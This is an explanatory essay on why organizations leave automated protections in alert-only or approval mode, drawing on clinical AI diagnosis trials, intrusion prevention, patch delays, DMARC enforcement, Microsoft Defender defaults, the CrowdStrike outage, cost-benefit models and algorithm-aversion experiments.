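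The newest diagnostic assistants use large language models and can handle cases that no one has written a rule for. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes one of them, MAI-DxO, which works toward a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft's study of the system, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, tested it and a group of generalist physicians on the same kinds of simulated case. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. This lead is far bigger than MYCIN's in 1979, and it extends beyond unusually hard cases. But like the MYCIN test, the study measured accuracy away from the ward, so nobody had to find time for the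 program or decide whether to trust it.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant built on OpenAI's model during real patient visits. The software ran in the background of the clinics' electronic record and checked the clinician's entries at several points in the visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to look at a red warning before going on but still made the decision. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

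At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then sent colleagues to coach the clinicians, tracked how each one responded and praised those who used the assistant well, and the share fell to about 20 percent. The random assignment and outside reviewers make the drop in errors fairly credible, even though OpenAI had an interest in a good result. About 4 percent of patients in each group later said they were not feeling better, and the small difference between the groups could easily have been chance.

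## Why do security teams often keep automatic response in alert-only mode?

Security teams get more warnings than they can read. Their software can usually act on a threat as well as report it, but many teams turn that ability off or require a person's approval first. This caution is reasonable because a wrong action can stop a business from working, and reliable automation takes a lot of engineering. But some automatic actions are far riskier than others, and organizations have often left protections in alert-only mode even when they were fairly safe to enforce.

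### From an alert to a response

Suppose malicious software begins encrypting the files on an accountant's laptop. A small program on the laptop, called a sensor, detects hundreds of files changing within seconds and raises an alert. An analyst or another program then performs triage, deciding whether the attack is real and how urgent it is, for example by checking which account started the encryption and whether other machines are affected. The team then tries to contain the attack by isolating the laptop from the network, disabling the accountant's account or blocking traffic to the attacker's server. Afterward, it removes the malicious software and restores the files.

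A team can also write its steps as a playbook that software carries out. When an employee reports a suspicious email, a playbook might extract the links, check them against lists of malicious sites, search every mailbox for copies and delete them. Vendors sell platforms for running playbooks as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). The team can put an approval step anywhere in a playbook, and the natural place is just before the first action that could disrupt someone's work.

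Many organizations seem to stop automating somewhere between handling alerts and responding to incidents. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 520 people for Murdoch's *2020 SANS Automation and Integration Survey*. About 24 percent reported a high level of automation in alert handling, but only 10 percent did in incident response.

The harm from a mistaken response depends on which machine it affects. If the software wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop, one person loses an afternoon of work, whereas isolating the server that takes a retailer's orders stops the retailer from selling. A team can therefore sensibly let software isolate laptops automatically while requiring approval for servers.

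### One detector, two modes

An intrusion detection system inspects a copy of the network's traffic and reports anything suspicious. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic, so it can also block suspicious traffic. Both can use the same detector. In Snort, a free program first released in 1998, each rule describes some suspicious traffic and begins with the action to take. If Snort is running in the traffic's path, an administrator can make a rule block traffic by changing its first word from "alert" to "drop".

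Vendors began selling prevention systems widely in the early 2000s. In June 2003 the research firm Gartner called intrusion detection a market failure because it produced many false alarms and needed constant monitoring, and predicted it would be obsolete by 2005. But many organizations that bought prevention systems ran them in detection mode, at least at first. Reliable counts are scarce, but the practice was common enough for some vendors to include a simulation mode, which recorded what the system would have blocked. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2007 described this mode as a way to adjust the system before letting it act.

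Security teams worried mainly about false alarms, because nearly all traffic is harmless and even an accurate detector will flag a lot of it. A prevention system could also fail and cut off the network, whereas a detection system that failed only stopped reporting. An attacker could also exploit automatic blocking by sending malicious traffic with the forged return address of, for example, an important supplier, causing the system to block that supplier. This objection to automatic action was stronger in security than on railways or in hospitals because attackers deliberately try to trick security systems.

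Waiting for a person to respond was also risky. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one database server to another, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. The whole worm fitted into a single packet of data, so it had already arrived by the time a detection system raised an alert.

### Patches that waited for approval

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw six months before Slammer exploited it. Several of the worst worms of the next 15 years also exploited flaws that already had patches.

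| Worm | Patch released | Worm began to spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 6 months |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 days |
| Conficker | October 23, 2008 | late November 2008 | about a month |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 days |

A patch that waits for an administrator to install it is a kind of alert-only protection. Some owners of machines that Slammer infected did not know they had the vulnerable database, which came bundled inside other products, so they were not refusing to patch it. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, because the health service's technology agency had told the trusts to install the patch.

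Administrators delayed patches mainly because a faulty one could break a working system. In 2002 Steve Beattie and colleagues weighed that risk against the risk of an attack, and calculated that the best time to install a patch was either 10 or 30 days after its release, when other people had found most of the faults. A company that waited 10 days would have been protected from all four worms in the table, but one that waited 30 would have been caught by Blaster and perhaps by Conficker. A short delay was therefore reasonable, but the risk of a faulty patch doesn't explain why machines were still unpatched after two months or six.

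Microsoft gradually took the decision about whether to install updates away from home users. In August 2004 a major update to Windows XP showed them a screen urging them to turn on automatic updates. From 2015 the home edition of Windows 10 installed updates by default, and users could postpone them but had no simple way to refuse them. Companies kept control over updates, and many continued to test patches before installing them.

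In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered US civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of learning about them. Before that, agencies had no deadline. The Government Accountability Office reported that they fixed 58 percent of these flaws on time in the first year of the order and 87 percent in the second, while the median time to fix one fell from 16 days to 6. In the fourth year the share fixed on time dropped to 61 percent. Officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown that furloughed many of the staff responsible for the repairs. If they were right, the agencies still relied on people for work that software could have done during the shutdown.

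Some delays came more from old equipment than from caution. A 2016 order gave agencies 45 days to secure certain firewalls and other network devices. They had dealt with only about half after six months and did not finish until October 2018. They had to replace many devices that were too old to repair, including some that important services depended on.

### Email authentication before and after an order

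Email is a cleaner test of why organizations stay in alert-only mode, because the same check can run with or without automatic response. Anyone can put a false address in the "From" line of an email, so a criminal can send a message that seems to come from a tax office. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and add a digital signature to each message (DKIM).

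A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner tell receiving mail servers what to do with a message that fails. To pass, a message must satisfy SPF or DKIM, and the domain that passes must match the one in the "From" line. If the owner sets the policy to "none", receivers get no instruction to stop failing messages, and the owner can ask for reports about them. "Quarantine" sends failing messages to the junk folder, and "reject" blocks them.

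Owners have a good reason to start with "none", because starting with "reject" could block their own mail. A government agency, for example, may have forgotten that a contractor sends its newsletter or that an old server sends its invoices. The reports reveal such senders. *Enhance Email and Web Security* (BOD 18-01), which DHS issued on October 16, 2017, required civilian agencies to start at "none" or stricter within 90 days and move to "reject" within a year.

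The email security company Agari found that fewer than 10 percent of federal domains were set to "reject" when DHS issued the order. A year later the figure was 74 percent, or 851 of 1,144 domains, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). Agari's competitor Valimail counted 655 of 1,315 domains, or half, up from 4 percent, according to PR Newswire's *Half of federal agencies on track with DHS email requirement* (2018). The two companies used different lists of domains, which probably explains much of the difference. Both found that many agencies were late. In DHS's own scans, the share had reached 92 percent by May 2019, according to GAO.

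Agari's list also included 65 domains belonging to the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which the order largely exempted. None of these domains was set to "reject", compared with 79 percent of the rest. The comparison is rough, because the military mostly uses .mil addresses for its email and may not have cared much about these domains. But private companies did not make a similar jump that year, so the order was very probably the main cause of the agencies' change.

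Fear of blocking real mail seems to have caused much of the remaining delay. Of the 278 domains that had no policy or only monitored, 250 were actively sending email, according to Fortra. An agency could set an unused domain to "reject" without losing any of its own messages. DHS officials also told GAO that many agencies struggled with DMARC's complexity.

Even so, the agencies did better on DMARC than on the order as a whole. Only 7 percent of the 83 agencies that GAO analyzed had met every email and web requirement for all their domains by May 2019. More than 50 relied on email suppliers that did not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption, and DHS had to grant a temporary exception. These agencies were unable to adopt the protection, which is different from refusing it.

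### When monitoring becomes permanent

Google and Yahoo introduced a weaker requirement in 2024, when they told organizations that send large amounts of email to publish a DMARC policy but accepted "none". Many organizations did only what was required. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a DMARC policy in July 2026, but only 46.9 percent of those applied "quarantine" or "reject" to all failing mail. That share had fallen slightly over the previous 30 days. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers 1.8 million domains, found a similar pattern, with 29.2 percent of all domains at "none" and 22.9 percent enforcing.

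According to British government advice quoted in DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap*, most organizations need to monitor for only about six to eight weeks before moving on from a DMARC policy of "none". But the most common policy in Berezin's data, used by 58,064 domains, is "none" with no request for reports. These owners have adopted the check on paper but turned off both blocking and the reports that would help them start blocking.

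Some have more sympathetic reasons. Sean Kamath, who runs a mail server for family members, commented under the article that large email providers already treated much of the family's mail as spam. Kamath feared that a stricter policy might make this worse and had no time to process the reports. Holding off seems a fair decision for a volunteer with fewer than ten domains.

Administrators used to have another argument for waiting, which was that a sender gains little from DMARC until many receivers check it. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), they gave this lack of a critical mass as the main reason for slow adoption, but only nine of the 4,000 administrators contacted answered, so their views may not be typical. The argument is also much weaker now because Google and Microsoft, which receive the mail for 38.6 percent of the popular domains that accept mail, both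 check DMARC.

Since 2018, the Dutch government has required its central agencies to adopt DMARC or explain publicly why they have not. More than 95 percent of their domains now have it, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), though that figure may include domains that use DMARC only for monitoring. Denmark ordered its public bodies in 2023 to move to DMARC's "reject" policy, and most have reportedly complied.

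### Microsoft changes a default

A supplier can also change which mode its customers use by changing the default. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects company computers, examines the files and programs connected with each alert and labels each file or program malicious, suspicious or clean. It then prepares an action to remove or contain anything malicious. Someone must approve the action first at the "semi" automation level. At the "full" level, the action runs immediately, and the customer can undo it later.

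Microsoft originally set Defender's default automation level to "semi". It later changed the default to "full" for new customers, and on February 16, 2021, it began moving existing customers who had signed up to try new features. Customers could switch back, and the change did not affect groups of machines for which they had already chosen a level. Microsoft's post *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021) gave three technical reasons: Defender detected malware more accurately, its investigations had improved, and customers could now undo mistaken actions.

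Microsoft also reported that customers on full automation had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels. The vendor's figure does not measure how much damage automation prevented. Customers had chosen their levels or kept the default, so those on full automation may have differed from the rest in size or in how often criminals attacked them. Microsoft published no figure for harmless files that Defender removed by mistake. It did report thousands of cases in which fully automated organizations had contained threats. It said other companies, still on the old default, remained at high risk because actions waited so long for approval, but it did not say how many. If there were many, then many customers who were supposed to have a person checking each action had nobody checking in time.

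Microsoft did not report how many customers switched back after it moved them to automatic removal. That number would help distinguish organizations that had decided against it from those that had never looked at the setting.

Defender can also stop an attack in progress by cutting a compromised account off from other machines. Microsoft says this feature has saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August 2023. That count includes simulated attacks by hired testers and again comes from the company selling the product.

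By 2026 the separate approval process for these investigations had disappeared. Microsoft told customers in *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) that from September 1 Defender for Endpoint would detect and respond automatically as part of its ordinary antivirus protection. Microsoft has been more cautious with email. Defender for Office 365 requires approval by default before it deletes a malicious message, though administrators can now let it delete some messages automatically, according to Petri's *Microsoft Launches Auto-Remediation for Email Threats in Defender for Office 365*.

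### What security teams say stops them

SANS surveyed security staff about automation several times before AI agents arrived. In March 2019, 59 percent said their organizations had little or no automation of key security and response tasks (Filkins, *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey*, 2019). The answers were very different two years later.

| Overall level of automation | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
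|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.1% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| Medium | 33.9% | 38.3% | 48.0% |
| Low | 46.3% | 44.2% | 15.9% |
| None | 12.4% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The jump in 2021 probably overstates the real increase. The pandemic sped up some projects, but the mix of respondents also changed, and business managers and auditors were now among the four largest groups. The survey also described the levels differently. In 2020 "high" meant systems that acted on their own, while in 2021 it meant extensive automation of key processes, which could still include a person's approval. The smaller rise from 2019 to 2020 is probably a better guide to the trend.

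The SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (June 2024) provides the most detailed figures on obstacles. About 68 percent of respondents named the engineering effort of installing and maintaining automation as one of the most challenging features of SOAR platforms, about 48 percent named the cost of the software, and 40 percent named immature or poorly defined processes. When SANS asked why organizations did not automate, 42 percent cited a lack of budget, 41 percent a lack of skills and 29 percent a lack of management support.

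The engineering effort is easy to underestimate. Some 59 percent of the organizations used more than ten security tools. A playbook has to exchange data with each tool it relies on, and it may stop working when a vendor changes one of them. The team also has to know exactly what it wants the playbook to do. Jake Williams, who founded the security firm Rendition Infosec, said that most of the processes customers showed him were not ready to be turned into an algorithm. His test was whether a team could give its written instructions to a teenager and trust the result.

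Security teams also often don't control the equipment they want to act on. In Filkins and Bromiley's *SANS 2021 Automation and Integration Survey* (2021), nearly half of respondents linked the risk of automation to their dependence on the IT department's processes and tools. *The State of Security Automation*, a survey of 266 professionals by the vendor Palo Alto Networks, found that 69 percent had to work with network or firewall administrators to resolve incidents. A security team that blocks traffic automatically may therefore break something that another department has to explain and repair.

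These surveys provide little direct evidence about fear of breaking working systems. That fear may underlie some of the other answers, since a team that worries about mistakes will spend more on engineering and testing. Practitioners do talk about it. SC Media reported in *Before automation can realize promise, companies have ground-level work to do* that Jay Spann, who worked for the automation vendor Swimlane, asked an audience whether they were comfortable with a procedure that would delete an email or block a sender "in every circumstance". Spann's warning is more credible because his employer sold automation.

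Organizations have automated most where the work is repetitive and mistakes do little harm. In the 2024 survey, 52 percent had automated their response to phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). Automated response to a full network breach was still mostly planned. Breaches are rarer and differ more from one another, so playbooks for them are harder to write and test.

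### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Cautious security teams feared that automatic tools would intervene when they didn't need to, and such interventions have sometimes done serious harm. On April 21, 2010, McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and removed it, which made thousands of computers restart repeatedly.

A much larger failure came on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But the effects were severe because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

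CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files describing new kinds of suspicious behavior, so the sensor can respond to new attacks without a full software update. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this detection method listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

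Nobody noticed the missing 21st item for five months, because the tests and the first files accepted any value in that field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the descriptions sent on July 19 required a specific value. The sensor tried to read the missing item, reached into memory outside its list and crashed Windows. The checking software had approved the file because it was also written for 21 items, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

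CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing when they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online ten days later.

The sensor crashed while comparing data, before reaching the step that determines whether to act, whereas McAfee's software had misclassified something harmless as an attack. Computers on which the sensor was limited to alerts would almost certainly have crashed too. The incident is therefore a strong argument against installing untested updates everywhere at once, but a much weaker one against letting security software block attacks.

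Even careful customers could not have protected themselves with the controls they had. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the sensor software, but this setting did not cover the files describing new attacks. Afterward, the company began sending these files to small groups of machines first and checking for problems before sending them to more. It also gave customers more control over where and when the files arrived, and added the missing checks to the sensor.

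Few customers left CrowdStrike, which reported keeping about 97 percent of its subscription revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024, only slightly less than before. Contracts and the effort of changing suppliers partly explain this, but customers also had little reason to believe that another company's automatic updates were safer. Microsoft kept Windows updates automatic, but in 2025 it required the security companies in its partner program to release their updates in stages and began testing a way to run their products outside the kernel.

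Far more machines crashed than the few hundred thousand that WannaCry is usually estimated to have infected, but the crashed machines kept their data, while WannaCry's victims often lost theirs. The comparison also leaves out the attacks that automatic updates prevented over the years, which nobody can count. Staged updates reduce the risk of another mass crash with fairly little downside, but customers who choose to be in the last group get the newest protection a few hours or days after everyone else.

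## Which reasons for refusal recur, and when is refusal the right decision?

Six reasons for refusal appear in more than one of the four histories: someone else gets the benefit, nobody sees the accidents that don't happen, automatic errors attract blame, operators lose authority, a better version may be coming, and the money might save more elsewhere. Any of these can be a good reason or an excuse. Telling which requires comparing the harm the automation would prevent with its expense and the harm it would cause, including by acting when nothing is wrong.

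### When enforcing mode pays

Enforcing mode pays when the harm it prevents in a year is greater than its cost in a year:

e × p × L > C + u × d

The example values below are invented, for a medium-sized railway.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of dangers the automation stops | 0.8 |
| p | Dangers per year that would otherwise do harm | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |
| L | Loss from each of those dangers | $200 million |
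| C | Yearly cost of the automation | $3 million |
| u | Unneeded interventions per year | 100 |
| d | Cost of each unneeded intervention | $10,000 |

Drivers stop at nearly every red signal on their own, so p is the number of accidents the railway would have without the equipment, not the number of red signals. The equipment prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $8 million a year. Owning it costs $3 million a year and unneeded stops cost another $1 million, so society as a whole gains $4 million a year.

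The railway may still refuse, because it doesn't pay for the whole loss. Let s be the share it pays through compensation, damaged trains and lost business. The railway gains only if s × e × p × L is greater than C + u × d. If s is 0.3, the equipment saves the railway $2.4 million a year and costs it $4 million. A railway that considers only its own finances will not buy the equipment unless s is above 0.5.

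Unneeded interventions also harm people outside the company, such as passengers who arrive late. A company that ignores their lost time will underestimate d and may automate too much. A bank could easily make this mistake by overlooking the harm to innocent customers it locks out of their accounts.

Some measures fail the test even if s is 1. In *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, a working paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Ellig and Horney (2016) reviewed the official analysis of American positive train control. The Federal Railroad Administration assumed the equipment would prevent 80 percent of the relevant accidents and estimated that this would save about $65 million a year. Maintenance alone would cost $816 million a year. On those figures, the safety benefits would not have covered the equipment's cost even if the railroads had paid for all the harm.

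### Ten hostile events in a million

Attacks are so rare among the events security tools examine that most of what even an accurate tool blocks can be harmless, a problem train protection mostly avoids. Suppose a tool checks a million events a day, of which ten are hostile, and blocks 99 percent of the hostile events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about ten hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in a hundred is correct. People who overlook how rare attacks are will expect a much higher share, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

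Whether the tool is still worth using depends on the costs. Suppose each hostile event would cost $5,000 and each block of harmless activity costs $100 in lost work. The table compares several possible improvements, leaving out the price of the tool.

| Version of the tool | Loss prevented per day | Cost of harmless blocks per day | Worth enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $49,500 | $100,000 | No |
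| Catches every hostile event | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Blocks 0.01% of harmless events | $49,500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Lets staff undo a block quickly, for $10 | $49,500 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Waits for a second, independent warning sign | $49,005 | $100 | Yes |

Better detection hardly helps, because the tool already catches nearly everything. Cutting the number of harmless events it blocks by slightly more than half would reverse the decision. A higher loss per attack would also reverse it. At $20,000 per attack, the original tool prevents $198,000 of losses a day, which outweighs the cost of blocking harmless events. Companies that lose different amounts per attack can therefore be right to make opposite decisions about the same product.

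The last row assumes that the second sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it, so only one harmless event in a million would show both. Real warning signs are rarely independent. An accountant who travels abroad with a new laptop will log in from an unfamiliar place on an unfamiliar machine, and may set off both. Waiting also gives an attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times to address this.

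Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through a similar case for a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on about one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting the system well before the share fell that low. He based this prediction on studies of power stations, factories and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments with security staff.

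False alarms are also a problem in alert-only mode. If the tool in the table only raised alerts, and an analyst spent five minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 84 hours a day, or more than ten full-time analysts. A much smaller team would have to ignore most of the alerts. An organization that rejects enforcing mode because of false alarms can therefore still have to deal with them while getting very little protection.

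Train protection is a much easier task because the system only needs to intervene near a red signal or a speed limit. In the American tests before 1922, proper stops slightly outnumbered unneeded ones, while the security tool makes 100 mistakes for each correct block.

### Six reasons and where they appear

The model leaves out some influences on organizations, such as blame and authority, and decision-makers may misjudge the quantities it includes. The table gives rough estimates of how much each reason contributed to refusal in the four histories.

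| Reason | Railways | Stock exchanges | Hospitals | Security teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others get much of the benefit | A lot | Some | Some | Some |
| Nobody sees the prevented harm | A lot | Little | Some | A lot |
| Automatic errors bring more blame | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Operators lose authority | Some | Some | A lot | Little |
| A better version may be coming | A lot | Little | Some | Some |
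| The money would save more elsewhere | A lot | Little | Some | Some |

Railways are the clearest case of one party paying while others benefit. In a 2004 study, the American regulator counted possible business gains from positive train control, such as lower fuel use, but assumed that competition would force railroads to pass about 80 percent of them on to customers, according to Ellig and Horney. The railroads disputed most of these gains. The regulator later pointed out that some railroads were developing the system anyway, which casts doubt on the railroads' claim that it had no business value.

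Incentives are similarly split in email, where a domain owner who sets DMARC to "reject" mainly protects strangers from forged mail. But split incentives cannot explain why Knight Capital, the broker with the runaway order router, had no automatic limit on it. Knight paid for nearly all of the damage itself, so its s was close to 1.

Knight's failure fits better with the difficulty of seeing harm that hasn't happened. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that measures taken now to avoid something unwanted later tend to spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. Rogers was writing about preventing addiction, but the same applies to braking equipment. At Southall, the risk was about 3 percent a year, so a manager who stayed for five years had an 86 percent chance of leaving before any accident, and would have seen the equipment's costs but probably not its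 benefits.

This reason matters less for stock exchanges because everyone notices a market crash and a trading halt, though nobody can see how the market would have behaved without the halt. Security suppliers partly address the problem with simulation modes and DMARC reports, which show in advance what enforcement would block. Railways could similarly count the times the equipment braked a train that was about to pass a red signal. Such a count would have given the New Haven railroad better evidence in 1928 than its accident reports did.

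The evidence that fear of blame leads to refusal is thinner. Kahn and colleagues write that Americans often blame drivers for crashes, but that blame often falls on the software when a car has been driving itself. If managers expect the same, they may prefer ten human omissions to one error by an automated system. The trial of blocked warfarin orders fits this. An ethics board stopped it because the block had harmed four patients, although doctors whose orders were not blocked went ahead with the dangerous combination much more often. But ethics boards have a special duty to protect people in trials, so this is weak evidence about ordinary hospital managers. Fear of blame has also led hospitals to keep too many alerts. Railway managers complained about cost and delays but said little about blame.

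Loss of authority mattered most in hospitals. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai were able to force the hospital to withdraw its ordering system because they could take their patients elsewhere. Train drivers also disliked some forms of automatic braking, but they had much less power over what their employers bought, and some of them welcomed in-cab signals. Whether operators can leave seems to matter more than how much they dislike a machine. Security analysts seem to object least, perhaps because they have more alerts than they can handle. When SANS asked why organizations did not automate, the most common answers concerned money, skills and management support.

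### The value of waiting

Waiting can make sense when a product is quickly improving or getting cheaper. Suppose a system costs $100 million today and would bring a net benefit of $8 million a year. If the price will fall by 10 percent next year, waiting saves $10 million and gives up $8 million in benefits. If the price will fall by only 5 percent, waiting saves $5 million, so the organization should buy now. Interest on the unspent money slightly strengthens the case for waiting, as does the risk of being stuck with bad equipment.

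Early buyers have sometimes done worse than late ones. Hospitals that installed Epic's first sepsis model got a poorer detector than those that waited for the second, and administrators who install patches on the first day run into faults that those who wait avoid. Britain's delay in adopting full automatic train protection gave engineers time to develop TPWS, which offered much of the same safety at a far lower cost. Stock exchanges had almost no such reason to wait, because an exchange can change a bad rule without scrapping equipment.

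An organization learns from waiting only if somebody else goes ahead. If every company waits 30 days for others to find the faults in a patch, nobody will have found them by day 30. American railroads had this problem for much longer. In 2004 the regulator estimated that the simpler of two systems would cost $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion to buy. In 2009 its most likely estimate was $5.5 billion, and by 2015 the railroads expected to spend more than $12.5 billion. These estimates covered somewhat different equipment, and the regulator said the first had left out installation. Still, years of waiting had not made the system cheaper or even produced a reliable estimate of its cost.

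The argument that money would save more lives elsewhere has a similar weakness, because it depends on somebody spending the money there. When the Illinois Central made this argument in 1938, it had no specific program to offer. In 2008 Congress put positive train control into the same law as training standards, crossing grants and more than a dozen other measures, but Ellig and Horney found no analysis comparing them. A hospital that improves its paper forms instead of buying a computer has a better case, because it can measure the result within months.

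### People who have seen an algorithm err

People may also refuse automation because they judge machines more harshly than they judge one another. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley linked disuse to false alarms. Later experiments tested whether people would abandon an algorithm for errors they would forgive in a person.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used information from business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been. Some participants first saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether to bet a bonus of up to $10 on the model's next predictions or their own.

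People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in another, which involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the human.

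One cause may be that people expect too much of algorithms. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, those who had not seen any predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about 6 correctly. Seeing its errors made people somewhat less likely to choose it. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 percent chose it if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55 percent if they had.

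The same researchers then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). They asked 288 people to predict students' test scores. Of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentile points. In a later study of 816 people, a limit of 2 points worked nearly as well as a limit of 10. With the 2-point limit, 68 percent chose the model, compared with 47 percent of those who could not adjust it at all. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

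Letting people make large changes to a model's predictions was less useful than letting them make small ones. In a study of 1,040 people, some could replace ten of the model's 20 predictions with any number they liked. They chose the model as often as people who could make only small changes, but their predictions were no better than those of people who could change nothing. This suggests that operators should have a little control over automation, with limits on how far they can depart from it.

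Many protective systems can't allow that kind of compromise. A doctor can slightly reduce a suggested dose, but a train either stops before a red signal or doesn't. The permissive feature that American railroads won in 1924 let a driver cancel the automatic stop entirely, so it was closer to the unlimited overrides that failed to improve predictions.

### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice and could revise their guess. On average, people moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 403 people did the airline task, and 88 percent chose the algorithm when the alternative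 was another participant, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was themselves.

The two sets of results are compatible because the participants in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappears as the errors people see from an AI system get smaller. People also seem to trust themselves too much, whatever they think of machines.

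Professional experience made this worse. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals took less advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they ignored more of it. Doctors and security analysts may also discount a machine's advice because of their expertise.

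Across many studies, the average dislike of AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) analyzed 32 experiments on ways to reduce this aversion and found a similarly small average benefit. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that price, accuracy, the stakes, speed and the default setting mattered most when researchers varied several features of the choice at once. Most of these factors are in the cost model, so many people who turn down an algorithm may be responding to its advantages and drawbacks.

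### From individuals to organizations

These experiments are better evidence about why a doctor dismisses an alert than about how a hospital decides whether to buy the software. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and they risked a few dollars on a prediction. They had no colleagues to persuade, no budget and no customers who would suffer if the algorithm was wrong. An organization can also run a trial, measure the results and overrule an employee who had a bad experience with the product.

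Organizations don't always behave like the participants in the 2015 algorithm aversion experiments, who accepted automation at first and dropped it after seeing it err. China's stock market regulator did follow that pattern in 2016, when it suspended its circuit breaker after four days. But American exchanges kept theirs after an unneeded trading halt in 1997 and changed the thresholds, and CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed after its faulty update crashed millions of computers. Many railroads refused train control before they had any experience of its mistakes, so algorithm aversion can't explain their refusal.

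The contrast between the US Army's use of Patriot and the Navy's use of AEGIS also suggests that an organization's rules can outweigh individual attitudes, because it seems unlikely that the two services happened to attract people with opposite feelings about machines.

The experiments are probably most useful for predicting what happens after an organization installs automation. Staff who see a few bad alerts may stop trusting any of them, even if the software still outperforms the staff on average. Management may then believe the organization is protected when staff are ignoring the alerts. The finding about small adjustments suggests that a little control may keep people using a tool they would otherwise ignore.

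### Do cost-benefit tests undervalue rare disasters?

The most important official refusals rested on cost-benefit tests. In *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain*, Evans (1996) acknowledged that full protection would certainly save lives but wrote that its costs far outweighed its benefits. The American regulator reached the same conclusion, estimating costs at about 20 times the safety benefits. Critics object mainly that such tests undervalue rare disasters and ignore what early adopters learn.

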